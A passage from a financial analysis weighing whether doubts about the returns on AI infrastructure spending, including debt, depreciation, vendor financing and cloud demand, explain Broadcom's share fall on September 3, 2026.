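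*Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData considers the returns on AI infrastructure spending uncertain and warns of widespread inflation if future revenue fails to justify it. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, is also concerned about inflation. He argues that technology companies are competing with governments for capital, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*. Higher inflation would tend to raise interest rates, which would make data centers more expensive to finance and reduce the present value of Broadcom's 2028 earnings. Wood's colleagues who cover Broadcom nevertheless recommend buying the shares.

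Meta's results give the sceptics some support. Its revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter. Excluding a large legal settlement, its operating profit grew by only about 11% and its operating margin fell from 40% to 35%. Meta said its new AI model, Muse, was very expensive to run, but it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expected six large buyers of AI infrastructure (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029. Oracle is the clearest example of the risk. Its long-term debt rose from $96 billion to $149 billion in a year, and S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, one step above junk. Its shares lost more than half their value between June and late July.

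The short life of chips makes early overspending harder to correct. A company with too many warehouses can wait years for demand to catch up, but accelerators lose value in the meantime. Short-lived assets such as processors made up about 75% of Microsoft's capital expenditure in the latest quarter, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

The assumed life of hardware also affects reported profit, because companies spread its cost over the years they expect to use it. Alphabet spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter. Spreading that over six years lowers annual profit by $5.6 billion, while spreading it over three would lower profit by $11.1 billion. The six-year estimate may be right, but after four such quarters, assuming three years instead would lower annual profit by about $22 billion more, or 14% of Alphabet's operating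 profit at its latest quarterly rate.

A third worry is that suppliers and investors are funding AI developers' purchases of chips and computing capacity. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing capacity. Broadcom guarantees most of the notes that pay for Anthropic's first TPU racks. Such arrangements can make demand look stronger than it would be if buyers relied on their own money. If a customer fails, a supplier that funded it could lose both its investment and its future sales to that customer.

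Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, quoted by Tsai, expected Anthropic's nearly $1 trillion of computing commitments to consume enormous amounts of cash. But Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, equal to 97% of its operating expenses, so its current business does not depend on supplier funding. It needs outside money mainly for the much larger capacity it plans to add.

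### Evidence that demand is real

Cloud companies reply that they can't add capacity fast enough. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). He expected revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

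Jassy has an interest in defending the spending, but the results support him. AWS revenue grew 39% in the third quarter, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Microsoft's Azure grew 48%. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103%, with an operating margin of 36%. These businesses are already profitable after depreciation, although much of the newest hardware has yet to affect their costs.

Customers have also committed to buying more. The value of Microsoft's remaining contracts with business customers rose 73% over the year to $677 billion, and AWS had a backlog of $578 billion. Some of those contracts depend on AI developers being able to pay. Amazon named OpenAI among the customers that had recently signed AWS agreements.

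The high price Anthropic paid for short-term capacity supports both sides of the argument. It caused much of Anthropic's loss, but it also shows that capacity was scarce. As long as the shortage lasts, owners should keep earning money from older chips, which makes a useful life of five or six years more believable. Sceptics worry about what happens when the new data centers open and the shortage ends.

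The large cloud companies still pay for most of the expansion themselves. Microsoft's cash flow was positive, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta covered almost three-quarters of their third-quarter capital expenditure from operating cash flow. Lenders remained willing to fund the rest. In August, investors ordered far more of the companies' bonds than were on sale, even though long-term US government bonds yielded more than 5%.

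The independent analyst Luke Lango said Alphabet had "a 'how do we pay for it' problem", not a lack of demand (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Lango noted that shareholders were now funding the expansion. Alphabet had announced $84.8 billion of new equity in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives thought the cloud results mattered more than weaker growth in search.

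Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on October 29, their largest one-day loss since the company went public. But search revenue had grown by 12%, below the 15% analysts expected, so AI spending alone can't explain the fall. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought the cloud business had performed as needed and that the problem was "everything else".

Investors responded more warmly to Microsoft in July, when its shares rose about 9% in extended trading after it reported faster Azure growth and left its spending plans unchanged. Bryan Hayes of Zacks Investment Research said the market seemed willing to accept that the spending was "buying something real" (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*). These were Microsoft's latest results when Broadcom reported.

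The evidence suggests demand is strong now, but it's unclear whether demand will support twice as much hardware in 2028, the most important question for Tan's targets. For demand to do so, cloud revenue would have to keep growing quickly after the shortage ends, when customers can bargain for lower prices.

### Do these doubts explain September 3?

The Reuters report in The Standard presented Broadcom's outlook as new evidence of strong demand while investors were examining the returns on AI spending. Competition and Broadcom's dependence on a few customers explain its lag behind other chip companies in 2026 better than general concern about AI spending, which should have hurt those companies too.

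Shares in three other companies that depend on AI rose on September 3, which suggests that new doubts about AI returns did not cause Broadcom's fall that day. Nvidia gained 1.8%, Microsoft 2.7% and Meta 3%, all more than the S&P 500's 1.1%. Broadcom trailed the index by 3.8 percentage points and the three companies' average gain by about 5 points. The comparison is selective, because Veiga named these companies as leaders of the rally, but it gives no sign that investors were abandoning AI shares.

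Nvidia is an imperfect comparison because of its $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face. But the deal probably explains only part of Nvidia's gain, since a 1.8% rise in a company worth trillions of dollars adds far more than $13 billion in value. Microsoft and Meta rose even more, so leaving Nvidia out doesn't change the result.

Falling bond yields are a bigger complication, because a rally caused by interest rates could have hidden a modest increase in doubts about AI. The yield on 10-year US government bonds slipped from 4.79% to 4.77%, and the two-year yield from 4.39% to 4.34%. Traders lowered their estimate of the probability of a Federal Reserve rate increase in September from 63% to 50%. The changes in yields were small, but they came after a sharp rise earlier in the week, and lower rates tend to help companies whose largest profits are several years away.

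But lower rates should have helped Broadcom too, since much of its value depends on earnings in 2028 and later. If doubts about AI had grown despite the rally, Microsoft and Meta would probably have risen less than the market, but they rose more.

The morning fits the sector explanation better, since chip shares in general opened lower, although Broadcom's own report could have contributed to that decline.

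Doubts about AI returns could still have hurt Broadcom in particular, even though Nvidia and Meta gained. Broadcom relies on Anthropic and OpenAI for most of its planned growth, and it would have to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying for its chips. Analysts raised both points on the September call.

Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and rents computing capacity to it, so its shares should also have fallen if investors had become much more worried about OpenAI's finances. Instead, they rose 2.7%. This isn't conclusive, because Microsoft can absorb a loss from OpenAI more easily than Broadcom can. But it makes a sudden loss of confidence in AI developers a less likely explanation than disappointment with Broadcom's own forecast and margins.
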